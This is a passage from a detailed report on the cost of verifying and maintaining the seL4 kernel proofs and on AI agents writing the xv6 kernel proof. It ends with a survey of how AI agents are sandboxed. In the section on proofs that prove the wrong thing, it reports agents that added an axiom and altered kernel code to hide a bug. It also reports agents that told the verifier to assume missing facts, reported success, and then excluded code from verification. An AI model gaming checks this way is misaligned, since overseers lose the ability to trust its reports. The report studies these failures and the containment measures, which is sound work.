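Solvers can save developers work after an edit, because they repeat the whole search and may leave nothing to repair. Verifying a new system call could take as little as an hour on Hyperkernel, which has a solver-friendly interface, while a simple new call in seL4 took up to a week of proof work. The seL4 work takes longer but is easier to plan for, since whoever proposes a change can see roughly which invariants it will affect.

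### How the 1979 objection holds up

Every reported change to seL4 took less than a fifth of the effort of the refinement proofs, and the small ones took about a thousandth. These figures contradict the claim that a modified program is as hard to verify as the original. Yale's CertiKOS team also reused whole layers of its sequential kernel's proof when it extended the kernel to several processor cores.

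A proof assistant removes the need for people to read most of a proof. After a change to seL4, a computer rechecks the 165,000 lines of refinement proof, and people work only on the parts that fail. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, however, assumed that people would have to read the proofs. Ringer and colleagues quote their prediction that program verification was "bound to fail" because its proofs would never receive the kind of scrutiny that mathematicians give one another's work.

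The argument's claim that programs are discontinuous, meaning that a tiny edit can have enormous effects while a large one may have none, holds up better. Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to prove. Re-proving also takes longer than programming. Even a small optimisation took two or three times as long to verify as to write, and the interrupts and page tables took several person-months to design and program but 18 to 24 person-months to verify.

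Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, admitted to mixed feelings about the original paper but stood by its main point, that a proof should explain why something is true and not merely confirm it. He also asked who proves that the specification is correct. Every change to a specification raises this question again, because somebody has to read the new text and decide whether it describes the right behaviour.

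How much the objection matters depends on how often a kernel changes. The fast path, the scheduler's new queue, the deterministic specification and the scheduler change for confidentiality all came after the team finished the original proof in July 2009. Together they had taken about 34 pm, or 2.9 py, by the time Klein and colleagues published their figures in 2014. That is about a quarter of the 11 py spent on the refinement proofs, and it accumulated in less than five years even though the developers avoided changes that would take a lot of work to prove. The total is a minimum because it leaves out changes without a published figure. Donaldson sees growing evidence that AI language models are good at repairing proofs, and argues that the objection would matter much less if they could update proofs largely automatically when code changes.

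## Moving proofs to new processors and keeping them current

The proof repairs described so far began with a change to the kernel or its specification. seL4's proofs have also needed a great deal of work because new processors replaced old ones, new versions of the proof assistant came out every year, and people who knew the proofs left the project.

### Which parts of a proof depend on the processor

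Much of seL4 handles data structures that its designers invented, such as capabilities, threads and message queues, and these work the same way on every processor. The rest of the kernel depends on the processor's design. A page table on 32-bit Arm has two levels, while 64-bit processors use three or more and lay out the entries differently. A system call or a fault causes a trap, in which the processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to the kernel. The registers that record the cause of the trap vary between processors, as do the program's registers that the kernel has to save. Each new architecture therefore needs its own hardware model.

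The proof is harder than the code to split into general and processor-specific parts. The invariant that no two objects overlap is the same for every processor, but some of the objects are page tables, whose sizes depend on the hardware. A proof about a general operation may have a step that relies on the size of an Arm page table, and that step fails for x86.

New processor features can also require new proof methods. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original seL4 verification, describes the security proofs for 64-bit Arm. On 64-bit Arm, seL4 manages virtual processors for guest operating systems and a floating-point unit for each thread. The kernel loads the contents of both into physical registers, which may keep their values when it switches to another program. The security proofs had not dealt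 with such objects before, so Barry's team had to develop new techniques.

### How the seL4 team separated the shared proofs

*Architecture Split*, a document in L4.verified's repository of seL4 proofs, explains how the team split each of many proof files into a general file and one file for each processor. Before starting Isabelle, the user sets a variable that selects the processor. Isabelle has to check the general files again for each processor, but people write them only once.

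Processor-specific definitions are in a separate namespace, so a general proof can't easily rely on one by accident. Some functions exist on every processor but work differently on each. General proofs can refer to these functions by name but can't use their definitions.

For example, the proof about turning free memory into new objects involves a processor-specific function for clearing memory. The team used to prove a fact about this function from its definition, but the general proof needs to know only that the function does nothing in the abstract model. In the reorganised version, the general file assumes this, and the Arm file proves it from the Arm definition. Each new port has to prove the same fact about its own version of the function. The assumptions in the general files therefore list what a port must prove.

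The team began with the abstract specification and its invariants, while each processor still had its own copy of the other proofs. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, reported that Proofcraft had finished separating the abstract invariants and was working on the refinement proofs. A copy of the L4.verified repository shows that this work was still going on in July 2025, when both refinement proofs were changed.

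The team had not yet separated the proofs of the executable specification's invariants. Copying a proof for a new processor saves some writing, but someone may have to repair every copy if the kernel changes later. McInerney lists reduced maintenance as one aim of this work.

### What the ports took

The table below shows when the team finished proving functional correctness for each version. Most of the dates come from a timeline in Sillitoe's *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (2026) and from the project's announcements.

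| Version of seL4 | Proof began | Proof finished | Published effort | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | April 2005 | July 2009 | 11 py for the refinement proofs; 20 py with tools | Australian government, through the research centre NICTA |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor support | Unclear | By 2018 | None | Unclear |
| 64-bit x86 | Unclear | 2018 | None | Unclear |
| 64-bit RISC-V | By 2018 | June 2020 | None | HENSOLDT Cyber |
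| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor support | By 2022 | 2024 | "A few person-years" remaining while the work was in progress | UK National Cyber Security Centre |

Only the original proof has a proper effort figure. The estimate for 64-bit Arm comes from a comment by Heiser under microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021). When a reader asked how many person-months it would take to repeat the RISC-V work for 64-bit Arm, he answered that the functional correctness proof was in progress and still needed "a few person-years of (highly specialist) time". If "a few" means three, that is about a quarter of the 11 person-years spent on the original refinement proofs. But his estimate leaves out the work already done, and nobody has published the final total.

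The RISC-V and 64-bit Arm proofs each took about two years or more, but elapsed time is a poor guide to effort because some of it may have been spent waiting for funding. In 2022, Proofcraft had funding for the 64-bit Arm invariants but not for the two refinement proofs or the binary and security proofs.

A port also needs further proofs after functional correctness. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, as it stood in May 2026, the x86 version still had no security proofs and no proof of the fast path for common messages, eight years after its functional correctness proof. The RISC-V version's fast-path proof was still in progress six years after its functional correctness proof. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft has since finished the confidentiality proof, two years after functional correctness. Buyers who want all the guarantees of the original 32-bit Arm version on another processor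 have had to wait much longer than they would expect from the table.

### New boards

Moving the kernel to a new board takes much less work if the proofs already cover the architecture of the board's processor. Each board has its own devices and memory addresses, which the kernel receives as constants. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Klein explains that the proofs used to depend on these constants in so many places that even a simple change required a verification expert. When Proofcraft began working on the problem, the proofs held for 5 of the 29 platforms seL4 ran on.

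Proofcraft has since been rewriting the proofs so that they hold for a range of values instead of one set. In a year, the share of Arm platforms with a proof rose from 13% to 90%. The proofs also held for one new platform without any work by proof engineers. Klein helped found Proofcraft and has an interest in the result, but the reduction in work is plausible because a different memory address doesn't change how the kernel works. The result doesn't suggest that the proofs could be moved to a new architecture, with its own page tables and registers, with as little work.

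### When a proof waits for money

The real-time version of seL4, MCS (mixed-criticality systems), shows how long a proof can take when it isn't all funded at once. MCS lets a system's builders control how much processor time each program gets. According to McInerney, it adds about 15% to the code, with new invariants and changes to old ones. In one loop, for example, the kernel combines a program's small portions of time until the next portion reaches a minimum length. The loop is certain to finish only if the program's whole time budget is at least that minimum, so the team had to make this an invariant of the entire system.

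An early seL4 roadmap listed the MCS functional correctness proof as "deferred to Q4'20". The seL4 Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, later paid for the start of the C proof. According to the Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, a gift from one of its members then paid for a framework covering the kernel's roughly 500 C functions, and the Foundation was still looking for money to do the rest. By 2024 DARPA was funding MCS work through its PROVERS programme, which aims to make formal verification usable by non-experts.

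Proofcraft finished the proof for RISC-V in 2026, more than five years after the date in the early roadmap. The proof must now be ported to 64-bit Arm. None of the organisations involved has published the total effort in person-years, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the work and how much from lack of funds.

### Upkeep when the kernel stays the same

Bourke, Daum and colleagues give the most detailed account of this work in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (2012), which draws on the seL4 verification and Verisoft, the German project that preceded Verisoft XT. They plotted the lines of proof in one part of the seL4 work over time. Bursts of work on new features followed the main refinement proof, and simplification and a long period of maintenance came next. Maintenance started well before the project ended and eventually became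 the main activity. They don't say how many person-months it took.

Some of this work comes from updates to the proof assistant. Isabelle had one or two releases a year that were not fully compatible with older proofs, so a four-year project might face four to eight significant updates. The seL4 team updated about once a year. Verisoft stayed with the 2005 version and set aside some of its budget to add important new features to it. Bourke and colleagues think staying with one version suits a project with a fixed end date, whereas regular updates are better for proofs that people will maintain for longer. The seL4 proofs are in the second group, and their repository shows the team adapting them to a newer Isabelle release in March 2022.

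The seL4 team's own tools also need updating. One of them, Levity, moved general lemmas out of specialised files so that others could find and reuse them. It relied on Isabelle's internal routines. By the time the team prepared to release Levity publicly, some essential routines were gone and others had changed so much that the tool needed rewriting.

A new compiler version may translate the same C code into different machine code, so someone has to repeat the proof that the two match. Heiser expected this to be the easier part of the 64-bit Arm port, but the proof can still go out of date. He reported in 2021 that the RISC-V proof extended to the binary, yet the May 2026 list of verified configurations gives binary correctness only for one 32-bit Arm board. It isn't clear whether the RISC-V result no longer holds for the current kernel or whether the list is incomplete.

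Information about the hardware can also go out of date or turn out to be wrong. When a hardware model is corrected, every proof that used the incorrect part may need repair, and the xv6 proof went through updates of this kind. For seL4, the best-documented example is the analysis of how long its operations can take, which produced the guaranteed limit on interrupt delays. According to Sillitoe, the analysis had become unusable by about 2017. Nobody was maintaining Chronos, the timing tool it used, and the kernel had changed. The team also had no reliable figures for how long the processor's instructions took, because Arm had stopped publishing them (Heiser 2026). Researchers re-established the analysis in 2026 for open-source RISC-V processors.

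Code outside the proofs also needs ordinary security maintenance. Version 17.0.0 of seL4, announced in *seL4 News* in the second half of 2026, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover and fixed problems in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems and advised users to upgrade because the release, like earlier ones, included security-relevant changes.

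### Staff turnover and checking time

Bourke and colleagues say that the main difference between a large proof and a small one is that no one person can understand all the details of the large one at once. By 2012 the seL4 repository had about 22,000 lemmas stated by people, and 95,000 including those generated by tools. A new team member had to find the relevant ones before proving anything useful. Learning Isabelle was less of a problem, because the project had local experts and good documentation.

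The team wrote a search tool that could find lemmas by their form as well as by name and that warned users who restated an existing lemma. Even so, people proved the same facts more than once or defined the same idea in slightly different ways, and others had to clean up the duplicates later. Naming conventions also decayed as people joined and left. Bourke and colleagues concluded that tools solve only part of the problem, and recommended good overviews of the main ideas and a mentor for every newcomer.

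Checking all the seL4 proofs took 8 hours, and checking Verisoft's took an estimated 12. Not every edit required a full recheck, but changing an early definition could mean several hours of rechecking before someone could return to their proof. The team therefore built a cache that skipped the proofs of lemmas whose statements and dependencies had not changed. Even with the cache, processing the remaining definitions and statements could take tens of minutes. Long waits also discouraged people from moving lemmas to the right file, which made duplication more likely.

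These figures are from 2012, and computers have become faster since, though the seL4 team now has several processor versions to check.

### How the proofs have grown

The seL4 proofs grew from about 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015. Between those years, Bourke and colleagues counted about 390,000 lines in 500 files in the whole repository. A typical doctoral thesis in Isabelle had about 30,000 lines.

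The three counts cover different things, and much of the growth came from the security proofs and other later projects. All three are also older than the x86, RISC-V and 64-bit Arm proofs. When each processor had its own copy of the refinement proofs, every port could add a great many lines, many of them nearly identical to existing ones. Counting the lines in today's repository would therefore exaggerate the amount of original work.

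### Who does the work and who pays

Proofcraft did most of the kernel proof work reported in 2025 and 2026. DARPA pays for its work on platforms and the real-time version through a team led by Collins Aerospace, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre funded the 64-bit Arm correctness proof. Trustworthy Systems, now part of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, works on research problems such as preventing leaks through timing. An Australian Research Council grant supported the confidentiality proof for RISC-V, whose main author, Ryan Barry, was then at Trustworthy Systems. He was at Proofcraft when he later presented the equivalent work for 64-bit Arm, which suggests that few people do this kind of proof.

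The seL4 Foundation has a small budget. In 2022 it was less than a third of the UNSW group's, according to *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022). The Foundation has spent money on automated testing, improvements to the proof infrastructure and the start of the real-time C proof (Andronick, *seL4 Foundation*). June Andronick runs both the Foundation, which raises money for proofs, and Proofcraft, the company that does much of the work.

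The seL4 Foundation said in *Funding the next big steps for the seL4 project* that many organisations were interested in each of the 64-bit Arm, multicore and real-time proofs, but that the investment was "above the pain limit of most single organisations". It offered to pool their contributions, but government agencies have paid for much of what has been finished since.

The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives target dates for the unfinished proofs but no prices or person-years. The table shows the targets as of March 2026 and what had happened by early October.

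| Proof | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality on 64-bit Arm | Second quarter of 2026 | Announced after the end of July 2026 |
| C proof of the real-time version | Third quarter of 2027 | Finished for RISC-V; port to 64-bit Arm to follow |
| Automatic proofs for new platforms | Third quarter of 2027 | Available for all Arm platforms; others in progress |
| Multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core | Third quarter of 2028 | In progress |

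The multikernel proof would be finished 19 years after the original one. The Foundation expects to provide gradually increasing assurance along the way.

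## How AI-written proofs change the cost

Several of seL4's later proofs waited years for specialists or the money to pay them. In 2026, MIT computer scientists Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich had AI agents do most of this kind of work for a proof of the teaching kernel xv6. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (published in September, revised in October) describes the proof, which took 102 days from first idea to finished theorem, including building a proof framework. AI subscriptions cost them less than $3,000, and they also rented machines from AWS and Google.

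### What the xv6 proof covers

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It offers the traditional Unix system calls, with processes, pipes and a file system, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Nobody designed it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed its bugs and made a few other changes, such as removing a debugging command that listed the running processes without taking the proper locks.

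The xv6 proof is about the kernel's binary, which has 8,725 instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or linker. seL4's refinement proofs concern C code. The xv6 instructions run on a formal model of a computer with eight RISC-V cores. The model of the core comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the architecture, and is written in Sail, a language for describing processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the serial console, the interrupt controller, the disk and power failures. Their proof therefore covers start-up code, handwritten assembly and devices that write directly to memory, which seL4's functional correctness proof leaves out.

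The main theorem restricts what may appear on the console. If a user types a command that echoes "hello world", the system may print only those words or one of a fixed list of errors, for example when memory runs out. This holds however the cores' operations interleave, and even if the power fails at any moment. The theorem also covers files that survive a restart and commands joined so that one reads another's output.

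A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, which blocks the system calls for opening files and killing other processes. The program can still write to the console, which may then show anything until the next restart. The program cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change files only through those its parent had already opened.

The theorem has three notable gaps. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it, because the proof covers safety (nothing forbidden happens) but not liveness (something useful eventually happens). Kaashoek and Zeldovich answer that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see it print, but the CertiKOS team proved that every system call in its kernel returns. The proof also doesn't cover non-interference, so one process might be able to learn another's data. This omission makes the xv6 proof look like less work, since of the proofs added later to seL4,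 confidentiality took the most work. Finally, the model assumes that all cores see writes to memory in a single order. RISC-V lets processors reorder writes more freely, so the theorem does not apply to every RISC-V chip.

### Ownership of memory and the bugs it exposed

To deal with eight cores, the proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which every register and memory location has an owner. Code may use a location only while its proof holds that ownership. Suppose a lock protects a counter, and P stands for ownership of the counter. The invariant for the lock is that

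either the lock word is 0 and the lock holds P, or the lock word is 1 and P is with whoever took the lock.

To take the lock, a core writes 1 into the lock word and reads the old value in one indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the proof for that core gains P. The core then loads the counter, adds one and stores the result. The proof of this step can ignore the other cores, since none of them can own the counter. When the core releases the lock, its proof must give up P.

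A locking bug shows up in the proof as missing ownership. One xv6 function clears a finished process's record, including the field that names its parent. The function held the process's own lock, but a different lock protects that field, so the proof failed at the write. In another case, two parts of the kernel sent characters to the serial port under different locks. Each part had a correct proof, and the mistake appeared only when the final theorem had to assign one device to both locks.

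The proof has to cover user programs that nobody has written yet, so it cannot go through them instruction by instruction. It shows that whatever instruction a program executes, the core either stays in user mode with the same invariant or enters the kernel at the right place. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to weaken this invariant when they learned that one RISC-V instruction lets a user program put its core to sleep. The kernel regains control at the next timer interrupt.

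Proving things about machine code also means proving the compiler's optimisations. To find a process's position in a table, xv6 divides a distance in bytes by 360, the size of one record. The GCC compiler avoids the division. Since 360 = 8 × 45, it shifts the distance right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a number M for which

45 × M = 1 (mod 2^64).

For a distance of 720, the shift gives 90, and 90 × M = 2 × (45 × M) = 2, the correct position. The proof shows that this works for every record in the table. Few people would want to write thousands of proofs at this level of detail and rewrite many of them whenever the compiler produced different code.

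The proof exposed ten bugs in the xv6 kernel, one in its text-search program and one in RISC-V International's model. The bug in the model could bring back a page-table entry that another core had just removed. One kernel bug let a core run stale instructions left in its cache from an earlier process after a new program had been loaded. Another was a race that could make the kernel lose track of a file's record on disk. The pair were unsure about their fix for the race, and added it to the public version of xv6 only after the kernel proof succeeded with it. The total is far fewer than the 144 defects that only the proof found in seL4's C code, but that code was new, whereas students had already worked through xv6 in class.

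### What the agents used

Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in up to eight sessions at once. They took the figures below from Claude Code's transcripts and the project's files. About 9% of the sessions are missing because Claude Code deletes old transcripts, so the counts of prompts, hours and tokens are somewhat low. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

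| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rocq code written by agents | 1,266,274 lines |
| Rocq code generated by other tools | 331,166 lines |
| Prompts typed by the two researchers | 6,058, with 160,091 words |
| Agent running time | 2,153 hours |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion, of which 171.8 billion came from a cache |
| Output tokens | 235.3 million |

About 265,000 of the written lines are not specific to xv6. They cover instructions, devices and memory, and another project using the same hardware model could reuse them. The rest is long partly because the agents wrote a special-purpose proof for each step. People usually avoid writing such proofs by relying on general automation, but special-purpose proofs are faster to check. Checking everything takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

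### Recomputing the price

The $3,000 bought subscriptions, which charge a flat fee. A buyer who paid for each token would have paid much more. The estimate below uses the price structure of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models in late 2025, when input read from a cache cost a tenth of the normal input price and output cost five times that price. If p is the price in dollars of a million fresh input tokens, the whole project cost

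p × (2,500 + 171,800 ÷ 10 + 5 × 235.3) ≈ 20,860 × p.

At Opus 4.5's launch price in November 2025 (p = $5), the estimate is about $104,000, or 35 times the subscription fees. It is about $63,000 at Sonnet's price of $3 and about $209,000 at twice the Opus price. The researchers used Opus and Sonnet for well-defined tasks and Fable, a stronger model, to plan large changes, but they don't break the tokens down by model, so the estimate can't be more exact. Cached input accounts for over 80% of the estimated cost. The agents read about 350,000 tokens per action, mostly their own earlier conversation.

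The two researchers' time is harder to estimate. Typing 160,091 words at 40 words a minute would take 67 hours, but the whole job took far longer because they also had to read the replies and think about the design. Five minutes per prompt would come to 505 hours, or about 3 person-months. If both worked full-time for all 102 days, the total was 6.7 person-months, or 0.56 person-years, which is a fair upper bound unless they also worked evenings and weekends.

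| Item | Headline | Fuller estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Under $3,000 | About $104,000 at token prices |
| Two researchers | Not counted | Up to 0.56 py, or about $78,000 at the rate behind seL4's 2014 figures |
| Rented machines | Not stated | Not stated |
| Total per line of xv6 | About $0.45 | About $27 |

The fuller estimate is sixty times the headline figure, but still about a twelfth of the cost per line of seL4's proofs and tools, which is roughly $327 at the same labour rate. Senior researchers at MIT cost more than that rate, but doubling it raises the fuller estimate only to about $39 per line. The gap in human effort is wider, at 0.56 person-years against 20 for seL4.

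Some of the gap comes from the two researchers' experience and the tools they started with. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both men had worked on verified file systems since at least 2015. They also started with Rocq, the Iris framework and an official model of the processor. As with CertiKOS, the person-years leave out this head start. Neither figure includes upkeep. No person has read through the 1.27 million lines of proof, so maintaining it will probably require agents, and the cost will depend on what their suppliers charge by then.

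### Re-proving with agents

The proof is about the binary, so any edit to xv6 can move addresses throughout the kernel and break every proof that uses one of them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6 and could measure 25 of these updates. They also adopted three changes to the Sail hardware model.

| Change | Agent time |
|---|---|
| xv6 update, median | 35 minutes |
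| xv6 update, shortest | 2 minutes |
| xv6 update, longest | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 measured xv6 updates | 39.5 hours |
| Hardware model: fix for the page-table bug | 10.9 hours |
| Hardware model: new treatment of axioms | 1.7 hours |
| Hardware model: separate labels for reading instructions and reading data | 0.8 hours |

The median update needed two prompts, while even a small optimisation to seL4 took two or three days of proof work. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of an xv6 update consists of correcting addresses, which seL4's proofs about C code never need. The longest update is closer to a real change in seL4, because it added a check to the C code, which changed a specification as well as moving most of the kernel's addresses.

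The table mostly omits changes to invariants, which were the hardest changes for the seL4 team. The researchers made these changes during development and did not time them separately, though they report that revising existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. Strengthening the system call specifications for the console theorem took many rounds of failure and revision, each lasting about an hour. Changing the memory model was harder. An agent adapting the disk cache proof to the new model spent two days finding problems in its own designs.

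These delays are still short beside the 9 person-months that the seL4 team spent re-proving its kernel after the change to the scheduler's queue, though agent hours and person-hours are different units. One well-documented kernel now supports Donaldson's expectation that AI will keep proofs in step with code. The 39.5 hours of updates make up 1.8% of all agent time, or about $1,900 if their tokens cost the average amount.

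After finishing in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate the whole development into Lean. This took some supervision, though far less than the original work. The Lean version has about half as many lines and checks about five times as fast. The translation also exposed a bug in the Lean code that Sail generates. In Sail, the test "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the generated code evaluated both and kept any side effects of B. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report how long the agent took. The port kept the same kernel and processor, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to move a proof to a new architecture, which has taken the seL4 community years.

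### What still needed experts

The agents were good at proving that a function met a clear specification, but poor at choosing the concepts to write one in. For the file system, they first described every function by its effect on the bytes of disk blocks, and the specifications grew long and broke easily. The agents could finish only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files, directories and a file system tree.

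Crash safety went wrong in a similar way. xv6 writes each group of changes to a log on disk before applying them, so that it can recover after a power failure. The agents wrote specifications that made every system call account for a crash partway through and the log replay afterward. The researchers required a strict boundary at the log, so that code above it could treat a whole group of changes as one step and only the proof of the log itself had to deal with recovery.

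For concurrent code, people also had to decide which lock or function owned which data. Once they had, the agents could do the proofs.

When the researchers gave an agent a large task that they did not yet understand well, it would add lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to a proof. They then discarded the work and wrote a more exact goal. The kernel's page tables, the safety of arbitrary user programs, and the file system's consistency after a crash each needed three attempts. The failed proofs were still useful because they showed where the specification was wrong, and they cost little to produce.

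Agents sometimes did part of the design work too. After the two days of failure with the disk cache, the two specialists had two other agents review the first agent's plans. The three agents exchanged drafts about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Agents may therefore take over more of the experts' work, but in this project the specialists still supplied the overall plan, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

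### Proofs that prove the wrong thing

A proof assistant rejects false steps, but it accepts theorems that are useless or rest on false assumptions, and agents produced both kinds.

While proving the function that allocates a file's record on disk, one agent ran into a bug in xv6 but did not identify it. It altered the kernel code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which hid the problem. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the project's automatic checks print this list, so people can catch added axioms mechanically.

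The list of axioms would not have revealed a second failure. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that every part was complete and to archive the finished plans. It replied that crash safety was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a crash had nothing to damage and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The plan for that part mentioned this in one of many bullet points, but neither researcher had read that far.

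The only way to catch an empty theorem is for somebody to read its statement and the definitions it uses. For the console theorem, these definitions come to 4,627 lines, plus the 21,212 lines of the official processor model. That is far fewer than 1.6 million lines, but many more than the roughly 1,400 lines that a reader of the CertiKOS theorem has to check.

The same behaviour has turned up with other tools. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with a solver-based verifier. When an agent could not prove some of its code, it had the verifier assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began excluding code from verification instead. He could not ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

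His agents also wrote correct proofs of incomplete specifications. For SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the standard derives each encryption key from several values in a fixed order. An agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded because no specification mentioned the order, and the initial exchange of messages also worked. Testing against an independent implementation exposed the mistake when the first encrypted packet failed. For a different encryption scheme, the standard's published test data showed that an encoding routine was correct only for the smallest key size.

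In the xv6 project, the hardware model was the most likely place for such a mistake, because the proof assumes the model is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing the model with an emulator, a physical RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. The first memory model was too simple to allow behaviour that the emulator showed, and the disk model completed requests in order when the emulated disk did not. Neither error could have caused a proof to fail, but either could have left a correct proof describing a machine that doesn't exist.

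### Evidence from other projects

Agents have been able to write long proofs for only about a year. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F\* (a programming language that includes proofs), dates the change to late 2025, and Donaldson noticed the same change in his own work. There is little evidence on cost, and the studies measure different things.

Philipp reports that agents reduced the human time spent on one encryption scheme by a factor of 20 to 40. A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 hours, on a comparable version, while Philipp supervised the agent for about six hours. That ratio is 40, and he lowers it to 20 to allow for his reviews and the time he spent writing instructions for the agent. He calls the comparison illustrative. It is between an inexperienced programmer and an expert supervisor, and both proofs show only that the program never fails while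 running, for instance by reading past the end of an array, not that it computes the right answer. Most of his 77,700 lines of code have this weaker guarantee, so his ratio doesn't apply to a functional correctness proof of a kernel.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measures what proof agents spend in Isabelle/HOL. Most agents edit a proof as text. They change a few lines, call the checker, and make further calls to find the error and see what remains to be proved. Each call resends the whole conversation, and each edit shifts the line numbers below it. The paper's agent edits the proof as a tree, and every edit returns the updated goals. On problems that both agents solved, it cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than an Isabelle agent from Amazon. Repeated input made up most of the estimated bill for xv6, so a similar design might reduce the cost of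 kernel proofs, though nobody has tried it on a kernel proof.

They also estimate what it would cost for agents to prove seL4. The proofs contain about 70,000 goals, or 140,000 counting those the team later changed or replaced. At $12.60 per goal, the average for one existing agent, proving them would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The seL4 refinement proofs took 11 person-years, worth about $1.5 million at the 2014 rate, so by this estimate agents would save little or nothing. But the $12.60 is an average across benchmarks that include competition mathematics, and many goals in a kernel proof are routine. At token prices, the whole xv6 project cost about a ninth of the lower figure. The estimate also assumes that somebody has already stated the 70,000 goals, so it leaves out the work of finding the invariants.

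The same reservation applies to tests on seL4's existing proofs. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a specially trained language model with Isabelle's automation. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, many more than Isabelle's automation proved alone. But people had already correctly stated and proved every theorem it was given. The result suggests that agents could take over much of the routine work of re-proving. It doesn't show that they could have found seL4's invariants, and the theorems the system failed to prove may include those that took people the longest.

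### From a teaching kernel to production kernels

The xv6 result is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich left the kernel largely unchanged. Unlike the Hyperkernel team, they kept the Unix interface, the fine-grained locks and the file system. A developer with a small existing kernel may no longer have to rebuild it before verifying it.

In other ways xv6 is an easy case. The theorem covers only a few kinds of device, none of them a network card. When the kernel runs out of certain table entries, it halts the whole machine, which would be unacceptable in a commercial product. The kernel also runs on only one architecture, with one set of optional processor features.

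We also don't know how the cost grows with size. If proof length grows with the square of the specification, as in parts of seL4, a kernel with ten times the specification of xv6 would need a hundred times as much proof. At xv6's rates, the tokens would cost about $10 million, and each full check would take 135 hours on the same machine. Growth may be slower, because the xv6 proof verifies each function separately, using only the specifications of the functions it calls. Verifying a second kernel several times the size of xv6, with the same records of tokens and prompts, would show whether growth is closer to quadratic or slower.

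The result also bears on two doubts Heiser expressed on his microkerneldude blog in April 2025, before agents could write proofs at this scale. He doubted that solvers would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. The xv6 proof does not conflict with this, because the agents wrote proofs for a proof assistant.

The xv6 proof is some evidence against his other doubt, that anyone would soon verify a kernel truly like seL4 for much less money. It cost a small fraction of what the seL4 proof did, and it covers several cores, interrupts at any instruction and a file system, none of which the seL4 proof had to handle. But xv6 is easier to divide up than seL4. Its file system, process table and device drivers have largely separate invariants, so agents could work on hundreds of functions in parallel once people had fixed the boundaries. xv6 also has no capabilities to revoke, so it needs nothing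 like the interdependent invariants that let seL4 reuse memory. Nobody has published an attempt to verify a kernel with such invariants from scratch using agents, so it is unknown whether agents could find them at a similar cost.

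## Whether AI agents could run on verified isolation by default

The xv6 proof suggests that verifying a small kernel now takes far less human work than it used to. Whether AI agents could run on verified isolation by default also depends on what software isolates them today, how much of it a proof would have to cover, and how many machines would share the cost.

### What confines agents in 2026

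An AI agent's language model usually runs on a server with graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. The commands it issues, such as those to edit a file or run a test, usually run on another computer or in another part of the data centre. A sandbox has to contain these commands.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three ways to contain an agent. In the claude.ai chat service, the agent's commands run on Anthropic's servers in a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug may escape. Anthropic therefore uses gVisor, a user-mode program that handles most of the container's system calls itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

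Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. At first it asked permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, but users approved about 93% of the requests and gave them less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, the agent can write only to its working folder and has no network access by default. The sandbox cut the number of permission requests by 84%. On both systems, the computer's own kernel enforces the limits.

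Claude Cowork, a product for office work, runs commands in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Anthropic chose this design because it did not expect office workers to judge whether a shell command was safe. Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the rest of the computer. Developers using Claude Code can choose similar protection, with documented options ranging from a sandbox around single commands to a separate virtual machine.

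Cloud providers also use lightweight virtual machines that start quickly. AWS built Firecracker to run them, using Linux's KVM. According to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), Firecracker powers Lambda and Fargate, two services that run customers' code without giving them a server to manage.

| Mechanism | Code that has to be correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's whole kernel |
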